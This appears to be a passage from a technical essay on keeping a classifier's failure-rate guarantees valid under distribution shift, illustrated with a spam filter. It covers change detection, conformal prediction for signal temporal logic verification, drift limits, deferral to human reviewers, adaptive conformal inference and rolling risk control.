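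| New probability | Observation at which the program noticed | Estimated time of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.5 | 976 | 492 |
| 0.4 | Never | None |
| 0.7, returning to 0.3 after 100 observations | Never | None |

Using only the latest 500 observations, Zhao and colleagues detected the change to 0.4 at observation 924. With narrower prior ranges, they detected the start of the brief change but not its end. When they applied both settings to a probability that stayed at 0.3, they got four false alarms.

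They also simulated an underwater vehicle whose sensor rate dropped from six measurements per second to two after 300 seconds. The program detected the change at 358 seconds and estimated that it had happened at 299 seconds. According to the updated model, the vehicle was now collecting too few measurements, so its controller could choose another sensor configuration.

Detection would be much slower for the filter because regime switches are rare. Suppose the prior range for $a$ ends at 0.00125, and 100,000 ordinary messages have produced 100 switches. If $a$ then doubles to 0.002, the observed frequency is expected to leave the range only after about 33,000 more ordinary messages. The analyst must also be able to see which regime each message belongs to. Even after a perfect update, the prediction is justified only until the next change, because the method assumes nothing about that change's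 timing or size.

### Limiting the distance between past and future

An analyst who has no Markov chain can assume a limit on how much the deployment distribution differs from the test distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a decision fails with probability 0.909% under test conditions and the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, it fails with probability at most 0.909% + $\varepsilon$ in deployment. The failure probability therefore stays within the promised 1% if the distance is at most about 0.09 percentage points.

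In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) use such a limit to predict whether a robot will complete its task safely. They write the requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which applies to numerical signals and can measure the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. A neural network predicts the rest of a run from its beginning. They compare the predicted margins with the true ones on calibration runs from a simulator, and find a correction large enough for a share $1-\delta$ of the runs, plus a small allowance for the finite sample. Subtracting this correction from a new prediction gives a lower bound on the true margin that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

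Standard conformal prediction requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. If the distribution can shift by a total variation distance of up to $\varepsilon$, the correction has to cover a share $1-\delta+\varepsilon$ of runs from the calibration distribution. The number of calibration runs needed grows as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\delta$, and the correction becomes infinite when $\varepsilon$ reaches $\delta$. With $\delta=1\%$, a finite correction requires at least 99 calibration runs without any shift, 199 with a shift of 0.5 percentage points and 999 with a shift of 0.9 points.

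The experiments permitted a failure probability of 20%. In an aircraft simulation with an estimated distance of 14.2 percentage points, the direct version of the method reached the intended 80% only when it allowed for the shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to groups of drones that must stay in contact. For a requirement on one drone, lowering the reference speed from 6 to 5.9, a change of less than 2%, produced an estimated distance of 17.2 points, most of the permitted 20. With five drones and a requirement on their communication, the uncorrected method again fell short of 80%.

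Both papers estimate the distance from hundreds of runs under the shifted conditions, which a user would not have before deployment. Zhao and colleagues say the limit is often not known exactly and treat it as a parameter for making the method more cautious.

For the filter, the distance between the old and new message distributions can also be a poor measure of harm. If $a$ doubles, the share of hard messages rises by 7.6 percentage points, so the distance can be as large as 7.6 points, but the failure rate rises by only 0.34 points.

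The method also covers only formulas about runs of limited length, and the distance between the distributions of whole runs grows with their length. Suppose failures are independent and occur at a rate of either 0.909% or 1.25%. The distance between the two distributions of outcomes is 0.34 percentage points for a single decision but about 90 percentage points for a run of 10,000 decisions, because the total number of failures is usually enough to tell which rate applies. A fixed limit on the distance between runs therefore can't be extended to the long run.

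### Justifying a drift limit

Past data can support a drift limit only if the drift follows a stable pattern. Suppose an operator has estimated $a$ in each of the past 12 months, and assume that every ordering of the past and future monthly values is equally likely. The chance that next month's value exceeds all 12 is 1/13, or about 8%. The chance that at least one of the next 12 values does is 50%, and over an unlimited future it approaches 100%. The highest value so far is therefore not a permanent limit, even under this generous assumption.

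A long-run promise only concerns the average, which is easier to bound. If 12 monthly failure rates have a mean of 0.85% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and are independent draws from one distribution, an approximate 95% interval for the long-run rate is 0.72% to 0.98%. The sample size is 12, regardless of how many messages the filter handled. Independence is doubtful when spammers learn from what worked last month.

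A limit on the speed of drift may be easier to defend, but the claim it supports eventually expires. Suppose a filter's average risk over the latest 100,000 decisions was at most 0.61%, and the risk can't rise by more than 0.1 percentage points per 100,000 decisions. The present risk is then at most 0.66%, because a higher value would put the recent average above 0.61%. The risk will stay at or below 1% for the next 340,000 decisions, and the operator has to renew the claim with fresh labels within that period. Restricting how many messages a new sender can send might slow the drift, but the operator would still need evidence for the 0.1-point limit.

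### Letting people take over

The second way to make a claim about the future is to change what the system does when errors accumulate. Cano and colleagues call a program that does this an enforcer. Their simplest enforcer overwrites each coin toss with heads when the share of heads is at or below the target and with tails when it is above.

An operator can't make the filter's answer right by decree but can pass a message to a human reviewer. For simplicity, assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If $k$ of the first $n$ decisions failed, the filter handles the next message only if

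$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\leq 0.01.$$

Even if that decision fails, the overall share of failures stays within 1%, because the reviewer handles the first 99 messages. This limit holds at every point in any sequence of messages, including one that an opponent designs.

Drift now increases the reviewer's workload instead of the error rate. In the long run, the filter can handle only a third of all messages if it would fail on 3% of them, and only 2% if it would fail on half.

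### Adaptive conformal inference

A better rule would hold back mainly the messages the filter classifies with low confidence. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced such a rule, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. The filter outputs a set of labels ("harmless", "harmful" or both), and the output counts as a failure if the set doesn't contain the true label.

To build the set, the filter scores how badly each label fits the message, for example as 1 minus the probability it assigns to that label. It then sets aside the worst-fitting share $\alpha_i$ of the true labels from earlier messages and includes every label that fits at least as well as the worst of the rest. A lower level $\alpha_i$ lets more labels qualify. The set contains both labels when $\alpha_i$ is below 0 and is empty when $\alpha_i$ is above 1.

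After each decision, the rule changes the level according to the outcome:

$$\alpha_{i+1}=\alpha_i+\gamma(\alpha-F_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target failure rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $F_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005, a failure lowers the level by 0.00495 and a correct answer raises it by 0.00005.

The guarantee for the long-run failure rate has a short proof that involves no probabilities. When the level is below 0, the set contains both labels, the decision can't fail, and the level rises. When the level is above 1, the set is empty, the decision must fail, and the level falls. A single step changes the level by at most $\gamma$, so it always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the changes over $n$ decisions gives

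$$\alpha_{n+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma n(\alpha-\bar F_n),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar F_n-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{n+1}}{\gamma n},$$

where $\bar F_n$ is the share of failures so far. Because $\alpha_{n+1}$ lies between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$,

$$|\bar F_n-\alpha|\leq\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma n}.$$

If the starting level is also 1%, the right-hand side is $199/n$. The permitted deviation is then about 2 percentage points after 10,000 decisions and about 0.02 percentage points after a million.

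A promise of "at most 1%" requires only an upper bound on the share of failures, and that bound is much tighter. The share exceeds the target by at most $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/(\gamma n)$, which here equals $3/n$. After 10,000 decisions, the share of failures can't exceed 1.03%, whatever the inputs were. Most of the two-point allowance covers a filter that fails less often than the target, which doesn't break the promise.

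### Meeting the target with poor answers

This guarantee covers the sets, not how often the original filter is right. A program that ignored the messages, answering "both" 99 times out of 100 and giving an empty set once, would have a failure rate of exactly 1%. The adaptive rule does something similar when drift makes the filter useless. An operator therefore has to report the share of undecided answers along with the failure rate. If people resolve those cases, the operator has to count their mistakes too.

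Failures can also cluster. Starting from a level of 0.01, 19,800 consecutive correct answers would raise the level to 1. The filter could then fail about 200 times in a row before the level dropped below 0 and forced it to answer "both". The overall share of failures would still be about 1.01%. Such a sequence is improbable in practice because the sets shrink as the level rises, which makes correct answers less likely.

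Forbidding empty sets is sensible because an empty set is a certain failure, but it creates a practical problem. A high level no longer causes failures, so the level can rise without limit while the filter does well. After 100,000 decisions at a failure rate of 0.5%, the level is about 2.5. If the rate jumps to 3%, the level falls by an average of 0.0001 per decision, so the answers become more cautious only after about 25,000 decisions. The running risk takes equally long to reveal the jump, because the level is effectively a record of the average so far.

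The operator can solve this by never letting the level rise above 1%. The upper half of the proof then still works, for a period that starts at any time. Any $m$ consecutive decisions contain fewer than $0.01m+3$ failures, so any 1,000 contain at most 12. However, the filter gives more undecided answers, because past successes no longer allow it to give bolder ones.

Recall can still be poor when the overall target is met. To prevent this, the operator can keep a separate level for the label "harmful" and update it only after messages whose true label is harmful. The same proof then bounds the share of harmful messages whose set lacks that label, where $n$ is the number of harmful messages.

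The rule also needs a true label after every decision. If the operator audits a random 2% of decisions and updates the level only after those, the proof covers only the audited decisions, and any claim about the rest is subject to sampling error. If the labeller missed half of the failures, the true failure rate would settle at about twice the target.

### Rolling risk control

Feldman and colleagues extended the rule in 2023 to losses between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a missed fraud message and 0.2 for a blocked newsletter, under the name rolling risk control. In the notation of Timans and colleagues, a parameter $\psi$ controls how cautious the answers are, and the update is

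$$\psi_{i+1}=\psi_i+\gamma(z_i-\varepsilon),$$

where $z_i$ is the loss from decision $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is now the target for the average loss. A loss above the target makes the next answer more cautious, and a loss below it makes the next answer bolder.

Timans and colleagues point out that $\psi$ sums the same differences between loss and target that their betting test uses as evidence. Rolling risk control, however, uses this evidence to change the answers directly and never raises an alarm.

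The method assumes that a larger $\psi$ always lowers the risk. This holds if the classifier becomes more cautious by adding labels to its prediction set, but it fails for a filter that must answer either "harmful" or "harmless". Blocking more messages reduces missed fraud but also blocks more newsletters, so beyond some point the average loss rises again. If spammers find wording for which even the best threshold gives an average loss of 5%, no value of $\psi$ can reach a 1% target, and the method keeps raising $\psi$ while the losses continue.
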